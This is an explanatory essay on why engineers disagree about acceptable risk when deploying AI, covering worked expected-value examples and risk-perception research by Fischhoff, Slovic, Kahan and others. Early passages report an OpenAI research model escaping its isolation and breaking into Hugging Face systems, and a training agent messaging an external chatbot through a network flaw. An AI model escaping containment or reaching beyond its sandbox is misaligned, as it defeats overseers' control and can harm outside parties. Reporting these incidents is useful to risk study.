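# Why engineers disagree about acceptable risk in deploying AI

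## What makes a deployment risk acceptable

In engineering and regulation, an acceptable risk is one that someone judges worth taking compared with the alternatives, including delay. In artificial intelligence (AI), the question arises at deployment, when a system is put to use outside the team that built it, whether among staff, selected customers or the public. People who advise on deployment often see the same test results and still disagree about whether to go ahead. Profession, employer, career stage and the culture of a field may each explain part of that disagreement.

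A decision to deploy depends on a person's risk estimate and risk tolerance. The risk estimate is their judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Risk tolerance is the highest estimated risk at which they would still go ahead, given the benefits. An engineer who opposes a release may think the system no more dangerous than its supporters do, but have a lower risk tolerance. Observers easily confuse the two and assume that the engineer's risk estimate must be higher.

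### From research to public release

OpenAI is a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes each stage in detail. During research, the model trains and works in an isolated environment, and the company relies on containment and monitoring. It does not yet trust alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm on its own.

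Staff then start using the model for ordinary work. The model can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this move as a large change in risk. Public release adds far more users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. Before that step, OpenAI runs further evaluations, publishes the results, and has outside parties test its most capable models. A safety review of the model and its safeguards precedes each move to the next stage.

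An engineer can therefore consistently favour staff use and oppose public release. A model that is held back can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, an undeployed OpenAI research model escaped its isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that research carries its own risks partly because models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training.

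### Accepting options

The debate over acceptable risk is older than modern AI and developed around nuclear power, chemicals and other hazardous technologies. In their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his co-authors argued that people accept options, not risks, and that risk is only one of an option's consequences. Fischhoff (1994), in an article also titled *Acceptable Risk*, illustrated the point with driving. A driver who overtakes a slow car accepts extra risk to save time. The same driver may delay a trip home until well after the bars have closed, because waiting is little trouble and makes the trip safer. No fixed level of risk explains both choices, and Fischhoff suggested that people might do best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk".

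The US Environmental Protection Agency also found no level of risk that was acceptable in every case when it surveyed health risks and existing standards to work out how to regulate pollutants such as vinyl chloride. The factors it considered relevant included how certain, severe and reversible the harm is, whether people choose the exposure, whether anyone compensates them, and what the alternatives offer. Some industries do use numerical limits on tolerable risk. Fischhoff objected that such limits leave the benefits unstated, so nobody can check whether the risk is worth taking.

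A company with a new AI model might release it now, release it to a few customers, test it for another three months, or shelve it. Whether an engineer finds the risk of immediate release acceptable depends heavily on which alternative they compare it with. An engineer who compares it with shelving the model is answering a different question from one who compares it with release after three more months of testing. An engineer who expects a competitor to release an equally capable model next week will also attribute less additional harm to the release, though that expectation may be wrong.

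### A worked example

Suppose a release is worth 10 units and a serious failure would do 1,000 units of harm. The units can be money or anything else in which the engineers are willing to compare gains with losses. If they care only about the average outcome, the release is worthwhile as long as the probability of failure times 1,000 is less than 10, which means a probability below 1%.

Engineer A puts the probability of failure at 0.5% and would release, while Engineer B puts it at 2% and would not. Engineer C agrees with A about the probability and about what a failure would do, but also counts harm to people outside the company and its customers, which A leaves out. That raises the cost of a failure to 4,000, so C would not release.

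| Engineer | Probability of failure | Cost of failure | Expected loss | Value of releasing now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | Release |
| B | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | −10 | Do not release |
| C | 0.5% | 4,000 | 20 | −10 | Do not release |

B and C vote the same way and reach the same total, but different things would change their minds. Evidence that A's testing was sound could persuade B. It wouldn't persuade C, who already accepts A's figure but has a break-even probability of 0.25%. To persuade C, somebody would have to reduce the failure rate below that level or change C's view of whose losses count. If researchers ask only how likely a failure is, C will seem to agree with A, despite voting with B. Researchers ask about tolerance less often than about probability, though one survey of AI experts did include a question about their own risk threshold.

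Engineers can also disagree because they value the benefits differently. An engineer who accepts B's 2% but values the release at 25 units, perhaps because it would speed up medical research, would go ahead with an expected gain of 5. Calculating expected gain this way means treating a small chance of a very large loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size. Many people reject that assumption, especially for irreversible harms, and would refuse some releases with a positive expected gain.

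Delaying release for more testing and repairs takes 2 units off the value of deploying. If this halves A's risk, the expected loss falls from 5 to 2.5, so testing first is worth 10 − 2 − 2.5 = 5.5, compared with 5 for releasing at once. If it removes only a quarter of the risk, the expected loss is 3.75 and testing first is worth 4.25, so A does better to release now. Testing first is better for A only if it removes more than two-fifths of the risk. Two engineers who share all of A's numbers can therefore still disagree about whether to delay if they expect the tests to catch different amounts. B and C would refuse to deploy even if testing halved the risk, because each would still expect a net loss of 2 units. They would need it to remove more than three-fifths of the risk.

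Testing can also be worthwhile when it doesn't lead to any repairs. B's 2% might combine a one-in-five chance that the model has a hidden fault with a one-in-ten chance that such a fault causes a serious failure. If a test that costs 2 units reliably reveals the fault, B can release the model only when the test finds none, which happens four times in five. This plan is worth 8 − 2 = 6 units on average. On these numbers B, who refuses to release today, should want the test.

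The effects of a real delay are seldom easy to quantify. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a flaw in the network set-up. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and staff stopped the job two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added blocks at two independent layers. The amount of risk removed during those eleven days can only be estimated.

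### Who bears the harm

C's concern for outsiders has a long history in the study of risk. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate from accident statistics how much risk American society had been willing to accept for a given benefit. He assumed that past behaviour revealed stable preferences, and concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.

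Starr's factor of 1,000 became well known but does not hold up. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted his data and found that voluntary risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit. For involuntary risk they got roughly the sixth power, but from only three data points, after dropping natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The two fitted curves cross, so no constant ratio separates them. The inputs were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while an equally reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen did accept that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure play an important part in what people will tolerate, which supports the direction of Starr's finding but not the factor of 1,000.

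The distinction applies fairly directly to AI. A company that signs up to try an experimental model has at least partly chosen the risk, but someone who loses their savings to a criminal using that model has not. An engineer who cares about this difference will want a lower probability of failure before a public release than before a trial with willing customers, even if the estimated danger is the same.

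Fischhoff went further and proposed that a technology's risk is acceptable to society only if the benefits outweigh the risks for every member of it. He was arguing against cost-benefit analysis that adds up gains and losses across a population. Its usual defence is that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but nothing obliges them to do so. In the example, outsiders account for 3,000 of C's 4,000 units, so at 0.5% they face an expected loss of 15. If the release were worth 30 units instead of 10, the overall sum would be positive even on C's figures, but the release would still fail Fischhoff's test if all 30 units went to the company and its users.

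He conceded that nobody can interview everyone a technology affects, and that his principle would need compromises in practice. He was equally sceptical of experts who claim to know what the public wants, because they meet the public too rarely and lead very different lives. This criticism applies both to A's silence about outsiders and to the weight C gives them.

### Who has to prove it

There is little evidence about rare failures in a new system, so the decision to deploy it depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the test results are consistent with any failure probability between 0.2% and 3%. An engineer who has to show that the risk is below 1% cannot do it, and neither can a colleague who has to show that it is above 1%. Whoever chooses which of them must prove their case therefore determines the outcome, even if the two agree on everything the tests found.

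OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

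Written company policies only partly settle which risks are acceptable. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), frontier companies currently decide this mainly through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. Companies apply these thresholds differently, and methods for judging a model's overall risk remain underdeveloped. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that such thresholds do not necessarily replace risk estimates and can encode risk tolerance implicitly. Whoever picked the threshold has therefore already taken a position on the question that divides A from C, perhaps without writing it down. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to stop development if a model reaches a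 "critical" level of risk and no safeguard can lower it. Below that level, the company promises to consider both risks and benefits, which does little to resolve the disagreement among A, B and C.

### The groups and the possible explanations

Research on these disagreements mostly compares four groups. Academic researchers work in universities and seldom take part in release decisions. Industry engineers build and maintain models and products, either at frontier labs or at firms that build on the labs' models. Researchers in the AI safety community work mainly on preventing severe harm from capable or misaligned AI, including human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control (existential risk). The AI ethics community works mainly on present social harms such as bias, surveillance and concentrated power.

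The groups overlap because academia and industry are workplaces, while safety and ethics are fields, so a safety researcher at a frontier lab belongs to two of them. Safety and ethics researchers may also oppose the same release for different reasons. A safety researcher might use B's probability of failure but expect the failure to do far more than 1,000 units of harm. An ethics researcher might object that the calculation leaves out a nearly certain harm, say 12 units of unfair treatment in ordinary use, which would outweigh the release's benefit even if nothing ever failed.

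Suppose a survey finds that safety researchers at a lab mostly answer like B and product engineers mostly answer like A. Selection could explain the gap, if people who already worried about AI applied for the safety jobs or managers preferred to hire them. Socialisation could also explain it, if the groups began with similar views and grew apart after years among like-minded colleagues. Incentives could matter too, since a product engineer's bonus may depend on shipping and a safety researcher's standing may depend on finding problems. Either incentive can affect what people say without affecting what they believe. Or the groups may have different information, because the safety researchers have read incident reports that the product engineers never saw.

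Researchers could in principle test each explanation. If the gap comes from selection, it should exist on the first day of work. If it comes from socialisation, it should widen with time in the job. If it comes from incentives, answers should shift when people reply anonymously or leave the company. If it comes from information, it should narrow once both sides have read the same reports, but only to the extent that they disagree about facts, and C disagrees with A despite having read everything that A has. Researchers can rarely use a single survey of people already in their jobs to tell these explanations apart, and the causes can also reinforce one another. A lab that rewards confidence about releases will, over time, lose some of the people who lack it, so an effect that began with incentives will come to look like selection.

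## Theories of risk judgement and the experiments that tested them

Since the 1970s, researchers have proposed several theories of why people judge the same hazard differently. Some concern the hazard, and others concern the values or job of the person judging it. The theories suggest how selection, socialisation, incentives and information might divide AI engineers, but very few participants in the experiments were engineers. Most were members of the American public or students, and the professionals were mainly judges, lawyers, auditors and valuers.

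### Dread and the unknown

Fischhoff's work on acceptable risk was part of a larger project with the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who wanted to measure what people mean when they call something risky. Their approach became known as the psychometric model. In a 1978 study they asked residents of Eugene, Oregon, to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, including how voluntarily people take on the risk, how well they understand it and how much they dread it.

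People who say that a hazard could kill many at once also tend to say that they dread it and that nobody can control it. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that replaces many correlated scales with a few dimensions, reduces most of these ratings to two factors. In Slovic's best-known version, published in *Science* in 1987 and covering 81 hazards, the "dread" factor combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. The "unknown" factor describes hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. People wanted stricter regulation mainly for hazards that scored high on dread.

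Slovic and his colleagues also asked several groups to rank the original 30 hazards by overall risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while a group of experts in risk assessment ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, while the League's members ranked them 22nd. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard causes in a year, but ignorance of those numbers does not fully explain the public's rankings. The League members and students who ranked nuclear power first also estimated that it causes the fewest deaths in an average year, but they feared a disaster.

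This comparison is weak evidence about professions. It included only 15 experts, among them a geographer, an economist and a lawyer, and few specialised in the hazards they ranked. The two factors also come from ratings averaged over many people. They describe how differently the average person sees nuclear power and bicycles, and may explain little about why one person fears nuclear power more than another does.

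An AI engineer who judges a model by the harm similar models have already caused resembles Slovic's experts. A safety researcher who worries about an unprecedented catastrophe gives more weight to the qualities that make up dread, as the public did with nuclear power. If the psychometric model holds for them, the two could agree on how many incidents are likely next year and still rate the AI model's overall risk very differently. Engineers who work with an AI model every day should also find it less "unknown" than outsiders do.

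### Worldviews and the selection of dangers

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky looked for the source of disagreement in people's ideas about how society should be organised. In *Risk and Culture* (1982) they applied Douglas's scheme of two dimensions, "group" and "grid". Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* describes group as the degree to which people depend on one another and value solidarity rather than compete and fend for themselves, and grid as the degree to which sex, age, lineage or office determines who may do what.

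Douglas and Wildavsky claimed that beliefs about danger help to sustain a way of life, because a group can more easily condemn people who break its norms if it believes that they put the innocent at risk. They also claimed that individuals gravitate towards the beliefs that support their own way of life. Their main example was the environment. Individualists, who value commerce, tend to dismiss environmental dangers because accepting them would lead to restrictions on it. Hierarchists tend to dismiss the dangers too, because they take warnings about them as an accusation that the people in charge are incompetent. People who favour equality and solidarity readily believe that industry is harmful because they already distrust it as a source of injustice. In Douglas and Wildavsky's view, disputes about risk are therefore part of an "ongoing debate about the ideal society".

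Testing this required a way to measure worldviews. Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, used opinion surveys from San Francisco and Oakland to build separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism, and later added one for fatalism. Other researchers found that answers to items on the same scale often correlated too weakly for the scale to be reliable. People could also score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, and the theory makes no definite prediction about which risks such people will fear. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, a persistent critic, found that the scales typically accounted for only 5 to 10% of the variation in perceived risk.

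Kahan, a law professor at Yale, replaced Dake's scales with two continuous ones, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism, so nobody can be at both ends of a scale. One individualist item is "The government should stop telling people how to live their lives." The scales have been consistently reliable in American samples. Kahan calls the underlying process cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group. He accepts that Douglas and Wildavsky might have objected to his interest in individual psychology, but he thinks accurate predictions matter more than fidelity to their theory.

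The items ask about welfare, women's rights and free markets, which divide Americans in fairly predictable ways. They may sort engineers less well at a company that recruits from many countries. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless found that individualism and egalitarianism were among the factors associated with attitudes to AI, in a survey of 3,524 US adults and 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree in computer science. The survey was correlational, so it cannot establish that these values caused the attitudes.

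### Who counts as an expert

If people's values shape their beliefs about risk, they might also shape their beliefs about what experts think. *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2010) tested this in part by asking about 1,500 American adults what most expert scientists believe. *Cultural Cognition and Risk Communication*, by Kahan, Braman and colleagues, used the data to estimate that 72% of egalitarian communitarians said most experts agree that human activity is causing global warming, compared with 16% of hierarchical individualists. Among hierarchical individualists, 44% thought most experts agreed that letting adults carry concealed handguns reduces violent crime, compared with 9% of egalitarian communitarians.

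These answers could simply reflect what each group had read, so the researchers added an experiment. They showed participants the photograph and credentials of a fictional scientist, then a passage attributed to him. The climate scientist, "Robert Linden", was a professor of meteorology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a doctorate from Harvard and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read that it was beyond reasonable dispute that human activity was causing dangerous climate change, and others read that this conclusion was premature. Similar pairs of passages were attributed to a nuclear engineer, on burying radioactive waste, and to a criminologist, on concealed handguns. Participants judged whether the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

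| Subject | Scientist's conclusion | Hierarchical individualists who saw an expert | Egalitarian communitarians who saw an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | High risk | 27% | 86% |
| Climate change | Low risk | 90% | 45% |
| Concealed handguns | High risk | 26% | 80% |
| Concealed handguns | Low risk | 89% | 45% |
| Nuclear waste | High risk | 63% | 88% |
| Nuclear waste | Low risk | 80% | 60% |

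These figures are estimates from a statistical model. *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, from The Journalist's Resource, gives figures within a few points of them. For example, it reports that 88% of egalitarian communitarians trusted the climate scientist when he stressed the risk. Linden's credentials were the same in both versions, so his conclusion caused the difference. The effect was smaller for nuclear waste, and most people in both groups accepted the engineer as an expert whichever side he took.

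People's judgements of risk also depend on who makes the argument. In another experiment with 1,500 people, Kahan and colleagues asked whether the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer, was safe for young girls. Among participants who read no arguments, 61% of hierarchical individualists and 66% of egalitarian communitarians said it was. The gap grew to 14 points when participants read arguments for both sides with no named advocates, and to 24 points when the arguments came from experts who each took the side their apparent worldview would suggest. When the experts swapped sides, the gap fell to 3 points, with 61% of hierarchical individualists and 58% of egalitarian communitarians saying the vaccine was safe.

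If something similar happens inside AI companies, product engineers might take a warning more seriously from the manager in charge of the launch than from a safety researcher, whom they expected to object. The studies do not test this directly, since they grouped people by broad political values rather than by job. The effect might also be small for AI questions on which a person's view does not yet signal which side they are on.

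### Reasoning soundly from different beliefs

Critics have offered another explanation for the results of the experiment with the fictional scientists. It is often reasonable to trust a source less when it contradicts something one has good reason to believe. For example, a patient whose doctor insists that smoking is harmless has reason to trust that doctor less.

Suppose Engineer D is 90% sure that a new model is dangerous, and Engineer E is 90% sure that it is safe. Both think there is a 70% chance that an outside evaluator is competent. They assume that a competent evaluator is right nine times in ten and an incompetent one is right half the time. If the evaluator then reports that the model is safe, the rules of probability imply that D should lower the chance that the evaluator is competent to about 46%, while E should raise it to about 79%. They now disagree about who is an expert,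 much as Kahan's participants did, although neither has a motive to protect a group.

The report should still lower D's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous, from 90% to about 72%. E's estimate should fall from 10% to about 3%, because the report reduces both engineers' odds of danger by the same factor, roughly 3.5. If D were protecting a group's beliefs, D's estimate might not change, or might rise. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish biased reasoning from sound reasoning by asking whether people trust a source, but they sometimes can by measuring how far people's estimates move.

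On that measure, the evidence for cultural cognition is weaker. In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, van der Linden and colleagues (2017) argue that Kahan's theory predicts that telling the public about a scientific consensus will push opposed groups further apart, and that this prediction has largely failed. They were defending their own research on consensus messages against Kahan's criticisms, so they are not neutral, but the dispute concerns the right kind of evidence.

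Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have criticized research on motivated reasoning more generally. In motivated reasoning, people evaluate evidence to reach a conclusion they want. Experimenters can randomly assign the evidence people see but not their politics, and people with different politics arrive with different beliefs about the facts, so an effect of those beliefs can look like an effect of political loyalty. Kahan and his co-authors accept a version of this point about an older study of how judges weighed research on the death penalty. They write that the judges' disagreement might have reflected motivated reasoning but was also consistent with unbiased reasoning by people who had seen different evidence beforehand.

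The criticism doesn't explain where the different starting beliefs come from. D may have become 90% sure by reading incident reports, or by spending years among colleagues who all thought so. In the second case, the group shaped D's starting belief, but D's response to today's report might still be entirely sound. For a company trying to settle a release decision, accumulating reliable test results should bring engineers closer together if they reason soundly from different starting beliefs, but may not if they are protecting a group's position.

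### Whether professional training protects people

Skill at careful, analytical reasoning may not protect experts from these pressures. Kahan, Peters and colleagues, in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, found that the Americans who understood science and numbers best were the most divided about the risks of climate change, perhaps because more skilful reasoners are better at finding fault with evidence they dislike. Later results are mixed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative US sample.

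Professional judgement involves more than general reasoning ability. *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Participants ruled, as if they were judges, on two cases that each depended on an ambiguous statute. In the first, a group had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and participants had to decide whether this counted as depositing junk or debris. Half read that the group was helping immigrants cross the border illegally, and half that it was building a fence to keep them out. In the second, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre that supported or opposed abortion, depending on the version. Participants had to decide whether the officer could be guilty without knowing that the leak was illegal.

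The identity of the parties was legally irrelevant, but it strongly affected the public's judgements. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% found against the immigrant-aid workers and only 41% against the fence builders. The pattern reversed among egalitarian communitarians, of whom 52% found against the aid workers and 74% against the fence builders.

The researchers then combined the two cases to estimate how much more likely people were to find a violation when that outcome suited their worldview. The estimate was 22 percentage points for the public, with a margin of error of 6, and 12 points for law students, but with a margin of 14. It was 2 points for lawyers and −5 for judges, neither distinguishable from zero. The judges' data were 20 times more likely if the true effect was zero than if it was 10 points, but only about three times more likely than if it was 5. The lawyers' data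 fitted 0 and 5 points equally well, so a small bias in either profession remains possible.

The same judges and lawyers also rated the dangers of climate change, nuclear power, legal marijuana and other contested matters, and they divided by worldview much as the public did. Their resistance to the influence of worldview seemed to apply only to legal reasoning.

Kahan and colleagues attribute this to pattern recognition. Experienced chess players recognise promising positions without calculating every move, and doctors recognise clusters of symptoms that suggest which tests to order. On this view, lawyers learn to notice the legally relevant features of a case, which keeps their attention off features that would provoke a political reaction. Practitioners develop this skill through training and by reviewing their successes and failures, so it does not carry over to subjects where they have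 had no such practice.

The study supports socialisation but does not rule out selection. It compared different people at different career stages instead of following the same people from law school to the bench, and people who find it easy to set their politics aside may be more likely to become judges. The students also came from only four law schools, and the margin of error for their results includes both no bias and as much bias as the public's. Agreement among judges does not prove that their rulings were correct, because the statutes were ambiguous and the profession itself sets the standard for a correct ruling.

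On this account, AI engineers with opposed politics should agree about problems their training and experience have taught them to recognise, such as whether a test was contaminated because the model had already seen the answers. They should disagree more about whether AI could cause human extinction or how governments should regulate it, because they have had little feedback on these questions. A release decision may involve both kinds of question. An engineer who is reliably impartial about test results might be no more impartial than anyone else about what society should do with them. Worldviews may also influence professionals more than this experiment suggests, since surveys have linked toxicologists' worldviews to their judgements about chemicals.

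### Assigned roles and private beliefs

An experimenter can rule out selection by assigning people's roles at random. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their co-authors randomly made participants the plaintiff or the defendant in a simulated $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides received the same documents. Before negotiating, each participant predicted what a judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for coming close. Despite this incentive to be accurate, plaintiffs' predictions were on average about $14,500 higher than defendants', a difference that came from the role.

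In a further experiment, some participants learned which side they were on only after reading the documents. The gap between the two sides' predictions shrank, and only 6% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% when participants knew their roles from the start. Knowing their role seems to have affected how people read the evidence, so it had less effect on those who had already read it. An AI company could apply this by having engineers record their risk estimates before they learn which team they will join or what the launch schedule is. This would be hard to arrange for engineers who already work on the product.

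Lawyers and law students show this bias too. Stark and Milyavsky, who randomly assigned 468 students at twelve US law schools to represent one side of a personal injury case, cite earlier findings that both groups are prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness when they represent a client. This complicates the reassuring result about lawyers and worldviews, because a lawyer may be able to ignore politics when interpreting a statute and still overestimate a client's chances. By analogy, an engineer whose political views don't affect a safety assessment may still be too optimistic about a product the engineer has spent a year building.

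In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 practising auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Half the auditors imagined that the company under review had hired them, and half that they were working for an outsider considering investing in it. Each auditor decided whether the company's proposed accounts complied with the rules and said what the right figures would be. Nine auditors later asked to be left out of the analysis.

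Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Their own valuations also favoured the company more, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .081). The published test statistic for the valuations implies a significant result, though the reported averages fit p = .081 better. The 8-point difference in approvals is modest, but the auditors had little incentive to favour either side, because their pay and careers did not depend on the answer and no client would see it. They also had reasons to be on their guard, since the consent form mentioned bias and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction.

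The researchers then tested whether people believe their own biased assessments. For this part, they recruited members of the public and students through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. In one experiment, 112 people negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents gave a public valuation and then a private one that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of eight professors.

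The private judgements leaned the same way as the public ones even though participants were paid for accuracy, and Moore and colleagues conclude that they believed their biased assessments. The researchers suggest that people may adjust their beliefs to avoid feeling like hypocrites, or that the arguments they have made for one side may come to mind more easily afterwards. If the second explanation is right, an engineer who has spent three months arguing for a launch could become more optimistic about it without wanting to.

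Anonymous surveys can therefore miss the effect of incentives in AI companies. If the job has changed what engineers or safety researchers believe, they will give the same answer anonymously as they would publicly, and a reader might wrongly conclude that incentives played no part. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this gradual change "moral seduction" and argue that it often leaves professionals unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

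Requiring people to disclose their interests may not reduce their bias. Jamal, Marshall and Tan (2016), in *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?*, studied experienced professional valuers. When a conflict of interest favoured the current client, disclosing it made their valuations more biased towards that client. When the incentive ran against the client, the valuers moved their estimates in the client's favour, apparently to show their loyalty. Declaring a large shareholding before a safety review may therefore not make an engineer more objective, although it could still help others decide how much weight to give the engineer's opinion.

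### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people's distance from a technology affects their confidence in it. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he argues that confidence does not rise steadily with closeness, so it is an oversimplification to expect a technology's makers to trust it most and people who know little about it to fear it.

The idea came from his research on the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The engineers and scientists who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them. Managers and officials who were committed to the missiles but had not produced the figures were more certain that the figures were right. People who opposed the programme or preferred a rival technology were highly uncertain. One of them was Senator Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, who supported manned bombers and publicly questioned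 whether the missiles would work. The trough is named after the dip in a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, where the committed users sit between the makers and the critics.

The graph sketches a pattern that MacKenzie saw in several pieces of research, and neither axis has a measured scale. It also combines distance with commitment, so it does not show whether users are confident because they haven't seen the awkward details or because their plans depend on the product. A team at University College London has used a related idea, "distance lends enchantment", to interpret a survey of AI researchers.

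Engineers can fall at different points on the graph. A researcher who designs safety tests at a frontier lab produces the evidence and knows which results were borderline. A software engineer at another company who builds a product on the lab's model is, in MacKenzie's terms, a user, and may see only a summary of the test results. If the trough exists in AI, the software engineer and the lab's executives should be more certain of the model's safety than the researcher who tested it, and outside critics should be less certain than any insider committed to the product.

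Greater uncertainty need not mean a higher risk estimate. Suppose the researcher and an executive both put the probability of a serious failure at 0.5%, with the same gain of 10 units from release and loss of 1,000 from failure as in the earlier example. The executive thinks every model of this kind carries that risk and that no test could reduce it. The researcher thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of a hidden fault, which would cause a serious failure one time in ten. Releasing now is worth 5 units to both of them. Now suppose a test that costs 2 units would reliably find the fault. The executive expects to learn nothing from the test, so running it first lowers the value to 3. The researcher would release only if the test found no fault, so running it first raises the value to 7.5. The researcher would therefore ask for a delay, and the executive would refuse.

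## Surveys of scientists on chemicals, nuclear waste and nanotechnology

In Slovic's early comparison of experts and the public, few of the experts specialised in the hazards they ranked. Between 1988 and 2010, Slovic and other researchers surveyed more than 2,000 scientists, many of whom studied or regulated the hazards they were judging. Their answers show whether specialists' views differ by employer, discipline, gender or worldview. But nobody questioned the same scientists before and after they took a job, so the surveys cannot directly show whether scientists already held their views or acquired them at work.

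### Toxicologists in industry, universities and government

Toxicologists study how chemicals harm living things. In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic published the first "intuitive toxicology" survey, which compared the views of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology with those of 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. *Intuitive Toxicology*, which Kraus later published under the name Nancy Neil with Malmfors and Slovic, gives a shorter account of the results. The survey topics included whether the dose determines the harm, whether animal tests predict effects on people, and whether society should reduce chemical risks at any cost.

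The public cared much less than the toxicologists did about the size of the dose. But the toxicologists also disagreed with one another. Those who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did, a pattern Neil and colleagues call an "affiliation bias".

The researchers then repeated the survey in Canada and Britain. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1995), in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, wrote to all 490 members of Canada's toxicology society and received 150 replies. In the British survey, reported by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 312 of 857 members replied. Two statements about animal tests allow a comparison between toxicologists with different employers.

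| Statement | Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | Canada | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| | Britain | 52% | 37% | 50% |
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, it will cause cancer in humans | US | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| | Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| | Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

The figures are the percentages who agreed. Industry toxicologists trusted animal tests about as much as, or more than, their colleagues did, but they trusted the tests less when one found cancer. In Canada, agreement was 26 points lower for the cancer statement among industry toxicologists and 13 points lower among academics. In Britain, it was 22 points lower in industry and slightly higher in universities. Industry toxicologists could have shown this pattern because they examined unwelcome results more critically than welcome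 ones, or because they knew more about how such tests can mislead. They did have more experience of testing products.

The gap between industry and university toxicologists was 27 points in the US, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The Canadian employer groups contained only 37 to 60 people each, so the margin of error on the 16-point gap is about 20 points. The margin on the British gap is about 13. Neither gap would be convincing alone, but in all three countries industry toxicologists were the least likely to accept the cancer statement.

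Among the British toxicologists, academics were over 15 percentage points more likely than those in industry to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs and in chemical pollution at work, which some industry employers may have had reason to play down. The gap was also over 15 points for suntanning, alcohol and nuclear reactors, in which a chemical or drug company has no obvious stake, so employers' interests do not easily explain all of the disagreement. This suggests that industry employed people who saw less danger in general, as selection would predict, although a relaxed attitude learned at work could also spread to other hazards.

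Women made up 38% of the academics and 23% of the industry toxicologists in Britain, and they generally gave higher risk ratings than men. This explains only a small part of the difference between universities and industry. Even if women were 30 percentage points more likely than men to call a hazard risky, their larger share of the academics would produce a gap of less than 5 points.

Academics also spent more time on research and had less experience of assessing risk, while industry toxicologists were more involved in managing it. Slovic and colleagues did not separate these influences statistically, and warned that this would take a study designed to do so. Only 31% of the Canadian society's members and 36% of the British society's replied, so non-response bias is possible too.

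### Disagreement about animal tests

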